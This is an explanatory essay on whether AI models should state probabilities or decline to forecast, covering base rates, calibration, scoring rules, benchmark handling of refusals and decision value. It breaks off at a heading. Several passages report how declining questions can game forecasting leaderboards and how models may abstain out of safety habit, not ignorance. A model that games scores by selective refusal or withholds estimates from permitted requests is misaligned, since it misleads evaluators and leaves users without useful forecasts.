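# When should an AI model give a probability about the future, and when should it decline to predict?

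## What can a model say when it is asked about the future?

People often ask large language models, the systems that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, whether a treatment will work or who will win an election. A model cannot look up the answer because the event has not happened yet, but it can reply in several ways, and people disagree about which reply serves the person asking. Some want the model to state a probability, while others would rather it declined to predict, at least when it has little evidence.

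In a hypothetical case with made-up figures, a relief charity ships food and medicine through a port where the dock workers' union is in dispute with the employer. In December the charity asks a model whether the dock workers will strike before 1 March. Strikes have followed 20% of similar disputes. A strike would leave the charity's supplies sitting in containers, but rerouting them now would mean paying for a detour it may not need.

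### Five replies

The model can decline to give a probability. It may write that it cannot predict the future and that much depends on the negotiations. The charity then learns nothing about how likely a strike is. The model can make this reply more helpful by naming things to watch, such as a strike vote or the date the contract runs out, but the charity still has to work out for itself how much each one changes the chance of a strike.

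The model can also hedge in words, as in "It is possible that they will strike." Strictly speaking, this declines to predict too, since it contains no probability, but readers infer one anyway, and different readers infer different ones. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) brings together experiments showing that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The word also suggests a higher likelihood when the event is a common one and, for equally common events, when the consequences are severe, so a charity that dreads a strike may infer a higher probability from "possible" than a bystander would.

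*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the numbers that 19 models assigned to eleven expressions of probability with a benchmark that pools 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do. The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average, against a human mean of about 37. That human mean combines readers who take the word to mean almost zero with readers who take it to mean almost fifty.

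Words such as "possible" tell a reader little about how likely a model thinks an event is. Sherman Kent, who worked on the United States' National Intelligence Estimates, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that one from March 1951 called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". The chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65/35 in favour of an attack, but the chairman and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20. Vague wording also protects the forecaster. Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* that a pundit who says a politician "could" win can claim to have been right whatever happens.

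The charity can at least check a bare "no" against the outcome. But "no" covers everything from a 1% chance of a strike to a 49% chance, and the charity might sensibly ignore the first and prepare for the second. A model could also be right 80% of the time by answering "no" to every dispute of this kind without reading about any of them.

The fourth reply is an automatic 50%. It looks like an estimate, but the model gives it because it has done no work on the question. Sometimes 50% is the best possible answer. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, where no added context or training data would allow a better answer. But a charity that relied on 50% in the dock dispute would prepare for a strike as if it were two and a half times as likely as the record suggests. One way to catch an automatic 50% is to ask for the probability of each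 possible outcome by 1 March: a strike, a settlement without a strike, or neither. If the model gives 50% to each, its probabilities add up to 150% instead of 100%.

The fifth reply, a reasoned probability, starts from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past, and adjusts it for evidence about this dispute. The 20% is the base rate, and the past cases it comes from are the reference class. Suppose that class holds 100 disputes at comparable ports, 20 of which ended in a strike. In 20 of the 100, the union's members had voted by this stage to authorise a strike, and 12 of those 20 disputes ended in one. In the other 80 there had been no vote, and 8 ended in a strike. If the members in the present dispute have voted to authorise a strike, the model can answer 60%. If there has been no vote, it can answer 10%. Because the model gives its reasons with the number,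 the charity can challenge them. It may know, for instance, that the employer improved its offer last week.

### When a probability can be right or wrong

Nobody can grade these replies unless the question is resolvable, meaning that it has a deadline and criteria that will settle the answer. "Will the dock workers strike before 1 March?" has a deadline but leaves open whether an overtime ban or a two-hour walkout by the crane drivers counts, and whose report decides. Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, recommends a test in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* that it credits to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A genuine clairvoyant, given the question, should be able to say definitely whether the criteria came true. To pass, the question could be whether members of a named union will stop all cargo work at the port for at least 24 hours, starting before 1 March, according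 to the port authority's notices. Without a deadline, as Pratt and colleagues note, a question can never resolve negatively, because someone can always argue that the event has not happened yet.

Even then, one outcome proves little, so the test needs many forecasts. If the model gives a strike a 20% probability and the workers strike, the model may have been wrong, or this may have been the one case in five. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so events given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time. Discrimination is how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that do not. A forecaster can be calibrated without discriminating at all. Suppose two forecasters assess 100 disputes whose outcomes match the past record. One answers 20% every time, while the other looks up whether the members have voted.

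| Forecaster | Probability given | Disputes | Strikes | Share that ended in a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the base rate | 20% | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Looks up the vote: members have voted | 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Looks up the vote: no vote yet | 10% | 80 | 8 | 10% |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but the first gave the same 20% to every dispute, while the second gave an average of 40% to those that ended in strikes and 15% to those that did not. A charity that already had the record would learn nothing about its own dispute from the first forecaster, though for a charity without the record, 20% would be a good deal better than a guess. Scoring rules such as the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, reward both calibration and the ability to tell which disputes are more likely to end in strikes.

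### Two reasons for declining

A model may decline to predict for either of two reasons. Abstention is declining because the model lacks the knowledge or confidence to answer, for example because it has no record of port disputes and no way to look one up. Refusal is declining because a rule or policy forbids an answer, as when a company tells its assistant never to comment on labour disputes. Forecasting sites have similar rules. Metaculus bars questions about the deaths of individual people, and its guidelines tell authors to avoid questions where the published forecast could itself harmfully influence the event. Both rules apply regardless of how much forecasters know. More information can enable a model to answer a question it abstained from, but it will keep refusing a question unless the rule, or how the model applies it, changes.

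The research literature uses the two words differently. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), calls every refusal to answer an abstention and sorts the grounds into those that concern the query, the model's knowledge and human values. It also counts an expression of uncertainty as abstention, which would include "it is possible". The first ground covers questions "beyond what any human or model could possibly know", which the survey says a system should abstain from answering. Read literally, that would apply to the dock strike and nearly everything else in the future. It makes more sense for questions that call for a fact. Nobody can know in December whether the workers will strike, but evidence does bear on how likely they are to do so.

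Declining for lack of knowledge and declining on safety grounds can look the same to a reader, and they are also partly alike inside the model. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set had one prompt that the model should decline for lack of knowledge, one that it should decline on safety grounds, and an answerable twin for each. In six models, the shift in internal activity from the answerable twin to the declined prompt pointed in much the same direction for both grounds, with a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 means identical. Signals that distinguished the two grounds emerged mainly in the later layers of the network. The prompts concerned topics such as personal data and the authenticity of documents, so it is uncertain how far the result applies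 to forecasts. Still, it gives some reason for caution about reading a model's statement that it cannot predict a strike as an admission of ignorance, because the cause may be a habit learned from safety training.

### What is missing and what nobody can know yet

Kent distinguished between uncertainty about existing facts and uncertainty about the future. In his example, a briefing officer reports that a newly photographed airfield is "almost certainly" military. Somebody knows whether it is, though the officer is not quite certain. The officer then says that the country will probably lengthen the runways. This may be something "no man alive can know", because the government may not have decided yet.

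The dock dispute involves both missing information and irreducible uncertainty, which no information available today could remove, as with a coin not yet tossed. Whether the union's members have voted is a fact that a model may not know. Even the negotiators do not know whether the two sides will settle in the last week of February. Researchers usually call uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge epistemic, and irreducible uncertainty aleatoric. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), an introduction to the subject, warns against treating the two as absolute, since a change of context can turn one into the other. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) goes further and argues that it makes no sense to call an uncertainty reducible without saying what data one can acquire. For the charity, that means the information it could get in December.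 The union's private plans would help a great deal, but the charity cannot get them.

A single probability can reflect both kinds of uncertainty. If the model has no idea whether the members have voted, it can weight the two cases by how often each has occurred: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%, which is the base rate again. Looking up whether they have voted would change the answer to 60% or 10%, but nothing the charity could find out today would change it to 0% or 100%.

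A training cutoff is the date after which a model has seen no training text. A model with an August cutoff and no web access will have no information about a vote in November, and it may have none about the dispute itself unless the charity describes it. Its forecast will be worse because its information is out of date, but it can still give one. If it assigns a 50% chance that the members have voted since August, the same arithmetic gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10%, or 35%, and it can add that news of a vote would raise this to 60%. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, lists outdated information and "predictions of future states" as separate causes of uncertainty. Researchers who test forecasting depend on the cutoff. Pratt and colleagues chose a model whose pre-training had ended in July 2022 and had it forecast, as of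 1 August 2022, events whose outcomes were still open on that date, because the outcomes of earlier events might have been in its training data.

### The case for silence and the case for a number

One position holds that a number without grounds misleads. A percentage looks like the product of a calculation, and the charity cannot tell from the figure alone whether there was one. For many of the most important situations, Kent wrote, evidence that would justify odds is simply not at hand, and the proper course is to say that the thing is possible "and stop there". He wanted to reserve the bare word for such cases, so that readers would take it as a signal to make contingency plans. Analysts have a term, deep uncertainty, for cases where, as *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) puts it, there is little chance of any consensus on how to quantify the uncertainty. The dock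 dispute could turn into one. If the quarrel is over automated cranes and no port in the country has been through that before, it is hard to say which past disputes are similar, and the 20% starts to look like an accident of who drew up the list. The October 2025 Model Spec leaned towards words as well. By default, OpenAI wanted its models to express uncertainty in conversational language and to avoid percentages unless a user or developer asked for them. (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a revision of the Spec in August 2026, with a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits.)

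The other position is that declining leaves the user to guess. The charity has to book its ships by some date, and if it does nothing, it is in effect betting that there will be no strike. If the model declines, the estimate is left to whoever in the office has the strongest opinion, and that person has probably read less about port disputes than the model has. Kent's view also supports this position. He was not sure whether the Soviets had even decided about Yugoslavia in 1951, but he still thought it was his office's duty to judge how likely an attack was and to find words that would convey exactly that. Under the Model Spec, a model that is asked why one company wants to buy another commits a violation if it answers "it's all just speculation"; it should offer the likely reasons and mark them as unconfirmed. The Spec also ranks a hedged right answer above no answer, and no answer above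 a hedged wrong one, but that ranking is hard to apply to a forecast, because a 20% forecast followed by a strike is neither right nor wrong.

Both sides reject an automatic 50%, and few people would object to the 60% if the vote had taken place and the record were sound. They disagree about the cases in between, where the model has little to go on beyond a few loosely similar disputes. Those who favour declining argue that the choice of reference class in such a case is nearly arbitrary, and that the charity will remember the figure and forget the caveat. Those who favour a number reply that the model can name the class it used, and that a rough 20% with its source attached is still better than any estimate the charity would have made by itself.

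## How do scoring rules grade a probability, and what grade does a refusal get?

Whether a rough 20% is better than no answer depends partly on how one grades the two replies. A scoring rule calculates a number from the probability a forecaster stated and the outcome. It can't score a reply that contains no probability, so whoever runs the test has to decide what score that reply gets, and the decision can change which forecaster ranks first.

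### The Brier score and the log score

The most widely used rule goes back to Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Forecasters of his day could exploit the systems used to grade them, because it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to predict the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, called this "playing the system" and proposed a score that would give forecasters no reason to do it.

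For a single question, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability f and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

(f − o)²

A model that gives the dock strike a 20% chance scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the workers strike and 0.2² = 0.04 if they don't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 0% or 100% scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, while 50% scores 0.25 either way. Brier's own formula adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, so on a yes/no question it gives twice these scores.

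The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A 20% forecast of a strike scores ln 0.2 = −1.61 if the workers strike and ln 0.8 = −0.22 if they do not. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is 0.

The Brier and log scores differ most near certainty. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a strike at 99.9% instead of 99%. If the workers strike, the forecaster gains almost nothing under either rule. If they don't, the Brier score gets worse by less than 0.02, while the log score falls from −4.6 to −6.9. With a forecast of 100%, the log score would be minus infinity. Metaculus prefers log scores because many of the events it most wants to forecast have probabilities below 10% or above 90%. However, no scoring rule can check the probability of an event so rare that it never occurs in the test.

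### Why it pays to state what one believes

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score. For the Brier score the proof takes a few lines. Suppose a forecaster believes that a strike has probability p but states f. With probability p the workers strike and the score is (1 − f)². With probability 1 − p they do not, and the score is f². The expected score is therefore

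p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p − 2pf + f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecast f doesn't affect p(1 − p). The other term, (f − p)², is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise, so forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is 20% expects a score of 0.16 for saying 20%, 0.20 for saying 0% and 0.25 for saying 50%. The algebra is the same if p is the true probability instead of a belief, which is why *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) treats the score as a measure of how close predictions come to the true probabilities, not of how well they sort cases into yes and no.

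The log score is also strictly proper. Its expected value, p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f), has slope p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero only at f = p.

There are infinitely many proper rules, and they share a geometry that Leonard Savage described in *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations* (1971). *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2007), by Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery, extended it to almost any kind of forecast. Each rule comes from a curve over the probabilities from 0% to 100% that bends upwards throughout, like a hanging chain. When a forecaster states a probability f, the score depends on the straight line that touches the curve at f. If the event happens, the score is the line's height at 100%, and if it does not, the score is the line's height at 0%. A forecaster who believes the probability is p therefore expects a score equal to the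 line's height at p. Because the line touches the curve at f and lies below it everywhere else, the expected score is highest when f = p. One such curve gives the log score, and another gives the Brier score with its sign reversed.

Some natural-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believes 20% but forecasts f would expect an average penalty of 0.2(1 − f) + 0.8f = 0.2 + 0.6f. This is lowest at f = 0, so the forecaster would do best to forecast a 0% chance of a strike. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives a similar example with a die. If the score is the probability given to the actual outcome, a forecaster averages 0.80 by giving a six a 5% chance, but only 0.72 by giving it the correct 17%.

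Specialists can also mistake an improper scoring rule for a proper one. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a public ranking of models and people by the accuracy of their forecasts. In 2026 it adopted the Brier Index, a more readable version of the Brier score calculated as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always saying 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first described the index as strictly proper in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. They withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers pointed out that on a single question the index depends only on the plain gap between forecast and outcome. The flaw has little practical effect, because in their simulation with only ten independent questions, the forecast that maximised the index was already very close to the honest one, and ForecastBench asks hundreds.

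### Calibration and discrimination inside the Brier score

A single average does not show why one forecaster beat another. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

To compute them, group the forecasts by the probability stated.

- Miscalibration is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all forecasts.
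- Discrimination, which Murphy called "resolution", is the squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, averaged in the same way.
- Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus itself. It depends on the events alone, so no forecaster can change it.

The base rate in the 100 past port disputes is 20%. The forecaster who looks up the vote gives 60% to the 20 disputes with a strike vote and 10% to the other 80. Both figures match the record, so miscalibration is 0. Discrimination is 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.032 + 0.008 = 0.04. Uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The Brier score is 0 − 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.12.

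| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the vote, says 60% or 10% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Always says 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Always says 50% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Looks up the vote, says 100% or 0% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The forecaster who looks up the vote scores 0.04 better than the base rate, and all of that gain comes from discrimination. Automatically answering 50% provides no better discrimination than the base rate and is also badly calibrated.

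The forecaster who looks up the vote and then answers only "yes" or "no" is right about 84 disputes in 100, yet scores no better than someone who says 20% every time, because the penalty for false certainty cancels out the benefit of knowing the vote. Saying "no" to every dispute scores even worse, at 0.20. Brier concluded that a rain forecaster with no skill at telling one day from another should state the long-run frequency of rain rather than name the more common outcome.

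The sum is simple because every question concerns the same kind of event. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that decompositions of the Brier score do not carry over readily to tournaments that mix topics and time horizons. The Brier score itself can still be averaged over mixed questions. It also reflects how much people lose by relying on forecasts to decide whether to act. If the probabilities above which they should act are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the score is proportional to their average loss.

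### What to enter when there is no forecast

None of these formulas can score the answer "I cannot predict the future". Suppose a model has the same information as the forecaster who looks up the vote. It gives a 10% probability for each of the 80 disputes without a vote, but declines the 20 with a vote because they seem too close to call. A second model declines all 100. For each declined question, the organiser can enter a probability for the model, award zero points or drop the question.

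| What the organiser does | Brier score if the model declines 20 | Brier score if the model declines all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Enters 50% | 0.122 | 0.25 |
| Enters the base rate of 20% | 0.152 | 0.16 |
| Enters the crowd's forecast (assuming the crowd looks up the vote) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Gives zero points | 0.072 | 0 |
| Drops the question | 0.09 | None |

The model would have scored 0.12 if it had answered every question. A refusal should not get zero points on this scale, because zero is the score for perfect foresight. Leaving declined questions out of the score also ranks the model that declined 20 disputes above an otherwise identical model that answered them.

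If a refusal is entered as 50%, it is scored like any other forecast of 50%. By the proof above, declining then gives a worse expected score than reporting the model's actual probability, unless that probability is also 50%, so the model has no reason to decline. But the penalty can be small. For the disputes with a vote, 50% is close to the right answer of 60%, and declining all 20 adds only 0.002 to the average score.

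The base rate is a fairer substitute forecast for a model that declines every question, since anyone with the record of past outcomes could have given it. It is harsher on the model that declined 20 disputes, because those were the disputes most likely to end in a strike. Using it would also require the organiser to choose a reference class for every question. Neither Metaculus nor ForecastBench uses it.

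If a refusal is graded as though the model had given the crowd's forecast, the model can expect a better grade by declining than by answering honestly when the crowd's forecast contains information it lacks. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) originally used this rule for questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, filling in missing answers with the crowd's forecast on the day the answers were due. It required models to answer every question and treated a gap as a model error. For questions generated from datasets, such as price series or counts of protests, it filled gaps with 50%. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that some might find the use of the crowd's forecast too generous, but they did not want anyone to gain an advantage just by copying prices from the market websites. The rule did not affect the best models, which answered every question.

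*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an outside analysis, calculates that a forecaster who always submitted the market price on the due date would have had a Brier Index of 72.26 on ForecastBench's market questions as of August 2026. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 239 scored no higher. If the original rule, which filled gaps with the crowd's forecast, had applied to all of them, a model could have matched or beaten nearly nine in ten entries on these questions by declining every one. According to Dominus, a model now has to answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and ForecastBench fills the gaps with 50%. Dominus mentions no exception for market questions.

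### Metaculus's baseline, peer and head-to-head scores

Zero points makes more sense once zero stands for some reasonable forecast. Metaculus arranges this by rescaling the log score.

On a yes/no question, its baseline score is 100 × (1 + log₂ q), where q is the probability given to what happened, so a 50% forecast scores zero and a perfect one scores 100. A 20% forecast of a strike scores +68 if the workers do not strike and −132 if they do. Over the 100 disputes, a forecaster who always says 20% averages +28, and one who looks up the vote averages +43. A forecaster who declines gets zero, the same as for a 50% forecast.

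A forecaster's peer score is 100 times their log score minus the average log score of everyone else on the same question. Suppose three forecasters give a strike probabilities of 10%, 20% and 50%, and the workers do not strike. Their log scores are −0.11, −0.22 and −0.69, and their peer scores are about +35, +18 and −53. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero. A hard question that lowers everyone's log score does not by itself lower anyone's peer score. In Metaculus tournaments, a forecaster who skips a question gets a peer score of zero for it, which equals the average peer score of those who answered.

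Metaculus's ordinary scoring also gives a forecaster zero for the time before their first forecast. The score on a question is an average over the whole time it is open, so someone who first forecasts one day into a five-day question scores zero for that day. "Coverage" is Metaculus's term for the share of the time a question is open when a forecaster has a forecast standing. Its tournaments for AI forecasting systems, known as bots, instead use "spot" scores, which count only the forecast standing at one set moment.

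The head-to-head score is a peer score between two forecasters, calculated only on the questions both answered. This is the fairest direct comparison, and it does not penalize a bot for entering a tournament late. But the result depends on which questions are excluded. Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* describes a bot that in September 2024 ranked 40th among the bots and first in head-to-head scores against a team of professional forecasters. On one question, about a music award, the bot gave a probability of 1%, while the median bot gave 62%. The answer was yes, and the bot lost 383 points. The professionals had not forecast that question, so it did not count in the head-to-head score. Metaculus attributed the difference between the two rankings to noise in general, and both rankings were provisional, with many questions still open.

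### How skipping questions can win

A forecaster who can choose which questions to answer can rank first without knowing more than the others. Suppose three forecasters all look up the vote and give the same probabilities whenever they answer. One answers all 100 disputes, another skips the 20 with a vote, and the third answers only those 20. The table shows each forecaster's average Brier score and how far it falls below the score from always forecasting 20% on the same disputes.

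| Disputes answered | Average Brier score | Average improvement on the base rate | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 4.0 |
| The 80 without a vote | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| The 20 with a vote | 0.24 | 0.16 | 3.2 |

The forecaster who skips the disputes that have a vote gets the better (lower) average Brier score, because those disputes are hard. Even a perfectly calibrated 60% has an expected score of 0.24. Someone who skipped them and said 20% to all the rest would score 0.10, which still beats the forecaster who answered everything. *An IRT forecasting model*, which adapts methods from educational testing, also objects that average Brier scores can make people look more or less expert depending on which events they choose to forecast. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting systems, therefore compares its systems by the difference between their scores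 on identical questions.

Scoring forecasts by their improvement over a common reference removes the reward for avoiding hard questions. The forecaster who skipped the disputes with a vote now comes last, because on the remaining 80 a forecast of 10% is barely better than one of 20%. But averaging the improvements still rewards another kind of selective answering, and the forecaster who answered only the 20 disputes where looking up the vote made the most difference now comes first. Adding up the improvements instead ranks the forecaster who answered every question first.

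Metaculus ran into these problems when it designed its rankings. It first ranked people by average peer score, and the top places went to lucky forecasters who had answered fewer than five questions. It then required at least 30 questions, and the top places went to people who had answered between 30 and 40. Raising or lowering the minimum only moved the cluster. Metaculus finally padded short records with imaginary questions scored at zero until they reached 40. Four lucky answers averaging +60 then count as 240/40, or +6, while a forecaster who has averaged +20 over 60 questions keeps the +20. That forecaster still has a motive to decline some questions, because any question with an expected score below +20 can be expected to lower the average. To remedy this, Metaculus has considered letting people choose, before their first forecast on a question, whether that question will count.

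Metaculus tournaments add up peer scores, so a forecaster's rank depends heavily on how many questions it answers. In the spring 2026 bot tournament, which had 297 scored questions, two bots had average scores good enough for the top five. One answered 137 questions and finished 21st, and the other answered 51 and finished 41st. They may have been better than their ranks suggest, or just lucky, and Metaculus adds up scores partly because a short record isn't enough to tell which. In a Metaculus review of what had worked for bot makers, one reported losing about 150 points by missing ten questions.

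ForecastBench compares models released years apart, which cannot all have answered the same questions, so it adjusts the Brier score for the difficulty of each question (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*). For market questions on the main leaderboard, the adjustment subtracts the Brier score of the market price. Dominus reports that in the institute's simulations, rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with forecasters' true skill, compared with 0.81 for rankings by peer score and 0.64 for rankings by the plain Brier score.

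The adjustment cannot fully make up for missing overlap. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, had no questions in common, so Bastani and colleagues had to link them through other models that shared questions with each. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that this is an extrapolation rather than a head-to-head comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in the answer, but Bastani and colleagues list the same limitation. Subtracting the market's score also does not fully correct for differences in difficulty. Dominus found that when a question was harder for the market, the average forecaster's score worsened by only about two thirds as much as the market's did. A forecaster could therefore look better just by answering only questions on which the market was unsure.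 The effect was much weaker among the strongest forecasters.

Questions can also drop out of a ranking without anyone declining them. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline can settle early only as a yes. Metaculus gives the example of 100 questions with a ten-year deadline, each with a 20% chance of ending in yes. After a year, about two will have settled, both as yes. On those two, a forecaster who said 50% to everything has a Brier score of 0.25, while one who correctly said 20% has 0.64. The 80 or so questions that end in no won't settle until the tenth year. For this reason, Metaculus left questions that resolved early out of its 2024 comparison of bots and professionals.

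Prizes bring back some of the gaming that proper scores were meant to prevent. Sempere and Lawsen argue in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that when only the top few places earn money, forecasters do better by distorting their probabilities, because an exaggerated forecast that happens to come true can lift them past more careful rivals. Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided its prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total peer score, with nothing for a negative total. It considers this "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, and says the squaring encourages people to answer every question and to answer early. Forecasters who expect to beat the average do have that incentive, but one who expects a peer score of −10 on a question raises their expected total by skipping it. A model that is weaker than the rest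 of the field could be in that position on every question in the tournament.

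## What does a decision-maker lose when a forecast is withheld?

Skipping a question changes a forecaster's score, but how much the person who asked it loses depends on what they would have done with the answer. Meteorologists work this out with the cost-loss model, a simple method that goes back to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström on weather warnings.

### The action threshold

In the model, which Richardson explains in *Predictability and economic value*, someone faces a possible loss L and can pay a cost C beforehand to avoid it. Suppose rerouting costs the charity $25,000, and a strike costs it $100,000 if it has not rerouted.

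| | Strike | No strike |
|---|---|---|
| Reroute | 25 | 25 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 |

Rerouting costs 25 for certain, and doing nothing costs 100p on average, where p is the probability of a strike. The charity should therefore reroute when p is above 25%. In general, the action threshold is C/L, the cost of acting divided by the loss it prevents. This threshold depends only on the user's circumstances, unlike a confidence threshold, which sets how sure a model must be before it answers.

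The same reasoning applies when rerouting prevents only part of the loss. If rerouted supplies still arrived late in a strike, at a cost of 20, rerouting would prevent a loss of 80 and the threshold would rise to 25/80, or 31%. Richardson also replaces money with utility, a measure of how much the user minds each outcome. A charity that could absorb many small bills but not one large loss should reroute at a lower probability than the costs alone suggest.

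A model can estimate the chance of a strike, but the charity has to supply the cost of a detour. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested how six small language models handle probabilities and costs. In one case a student has passed none of nine courses, and the model must decide whether to offer academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000 more than supporting them would have, so the threshold is 100/1,100, or 9%. When the researchers removed one of the costs, the correct reply was to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. A missing cost is therefore a reason to withhold a recommendation, but not to withhold the probability. Before extra training, the models chose actions that contradicted the probabilities they had just given, even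 when both costs were stated. They also changed those probabilities once they were shown the stakes. The charity would do better to ask such a model for the probability alone and do its own comparison with the 25% threshold.

### What the charity loses

With only the base rate, the charity never reroutes, because 20% is below its 25% threshold. Over the 100 past disputes, it would have lost 100 in each of 20 strikes, an average of 20 per dispute.

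If the model looks up the vote, it answers 60% for the 20 disputes with a vote and 10% for the other 80. The charity reroutes in the first group, which costs 500, and does nothing in the second, where 8 strikes cost it 800. The total is 1,300, or 13 per dispute. With perfect foresight, the charity would reroute only for the 20 strikes, at an average cost of 5 per dispute. A model that always declines therefore costs the charity 7 per dispute, almost half of the 15 that perfect foresight would save.

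The model could do just as much damage by declining only the 20 disputes with a vote because they seem too close to call. If the charity falls back on the base rate for those, it never reroutes and again loses 20 per dispute. The 80 forecasts of 10% are accurate, but the charity would have done nothing in those disputes anyway. These are the same 20 refusals that added only 0.002 to the model's Brier score when the organiser entered 50% for them. (A charity that had noticed when the model declines could treat each refusal as a warning, reroute, and lose only 13.)

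The loss also depends on what the charity would believe without the model. If it has no record of past disputes and guesses 40%, it reroutes every time and loses 25 per dispute. A model that gave only the base rate would save it 5 of that. But if the charity had the record and trusted the model more, a model that always answered 50% would lead it to reroute every time and lose 25 instead of 20.

### Users with other thresholds

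Other organisations ship through the same port, and a detour costs some of them more than others. In the table, each organisation still loses 100 if a strike happens and it hasn't prepared, and all of them are assumed to know the base rate.

| Cost of rerouting | Average loss if the model declines | Average loss with the 60%/10% forecast | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 11 | 4 |
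| 20 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 25 | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| 40 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 70 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

A user with a threshold below 10% reroutes whichever forecast the model gives, and one with a threshold above 60% never does, so neither loses anything when the model declines. The user whose threshold equals the base rate benefits most from a forecast, because without one that user has no reason to prefer either action. Richardson derives this result for weather forecasts in general, and *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports it for an AI weather model.

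A yes/no forecast helps fewer people than a probability does, because the forecaster has already picked one threshold for everyone. Richardson compared the two using five-day rain forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The yes/no forecast gave users with thresholds near 30% about two fifths of the value of perfect foresight, but it was worthless to users below 20% or above 60%. The probabilities were worth more to every user and had value over a wider range of thresholds. In the 2026 study of the AI weather model, one-day yes/no forecasts of unusually high or low values had positive value only for thresholds between about 6% and 56%, compared with 1% to 89% for probabilities. Outside its useful range, a yes/no forecast can do harm. The user who can reroute for 5 should always do so, but one who doesn't reroute when the model answers "no" loses 9 per dispute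 instead of 5.

Many real thresholds for acting are low. Richardson cites studies that put them at 3% for drying raisins, 2% to 5% for orchards, 1% to 12% for loading aircraft fuel and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter. People making such decisions need to know whether the probability of harm is nearer 1% or 10%.

Any single figure for the economic value of a forecast assumes a particular user. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) measures the value of models' forecasts by staking one dollar on each prediction-market question and recording the average return. The user here is a bettor, whose threshold for acting is the market price. A forecast that matched an accurate price would earn the bettor nothing on average. But if that price took account of the strike vote, the same forecast would save 7 per dispute for a charity that had never looked at the market.

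### Why free information does not hurt on average

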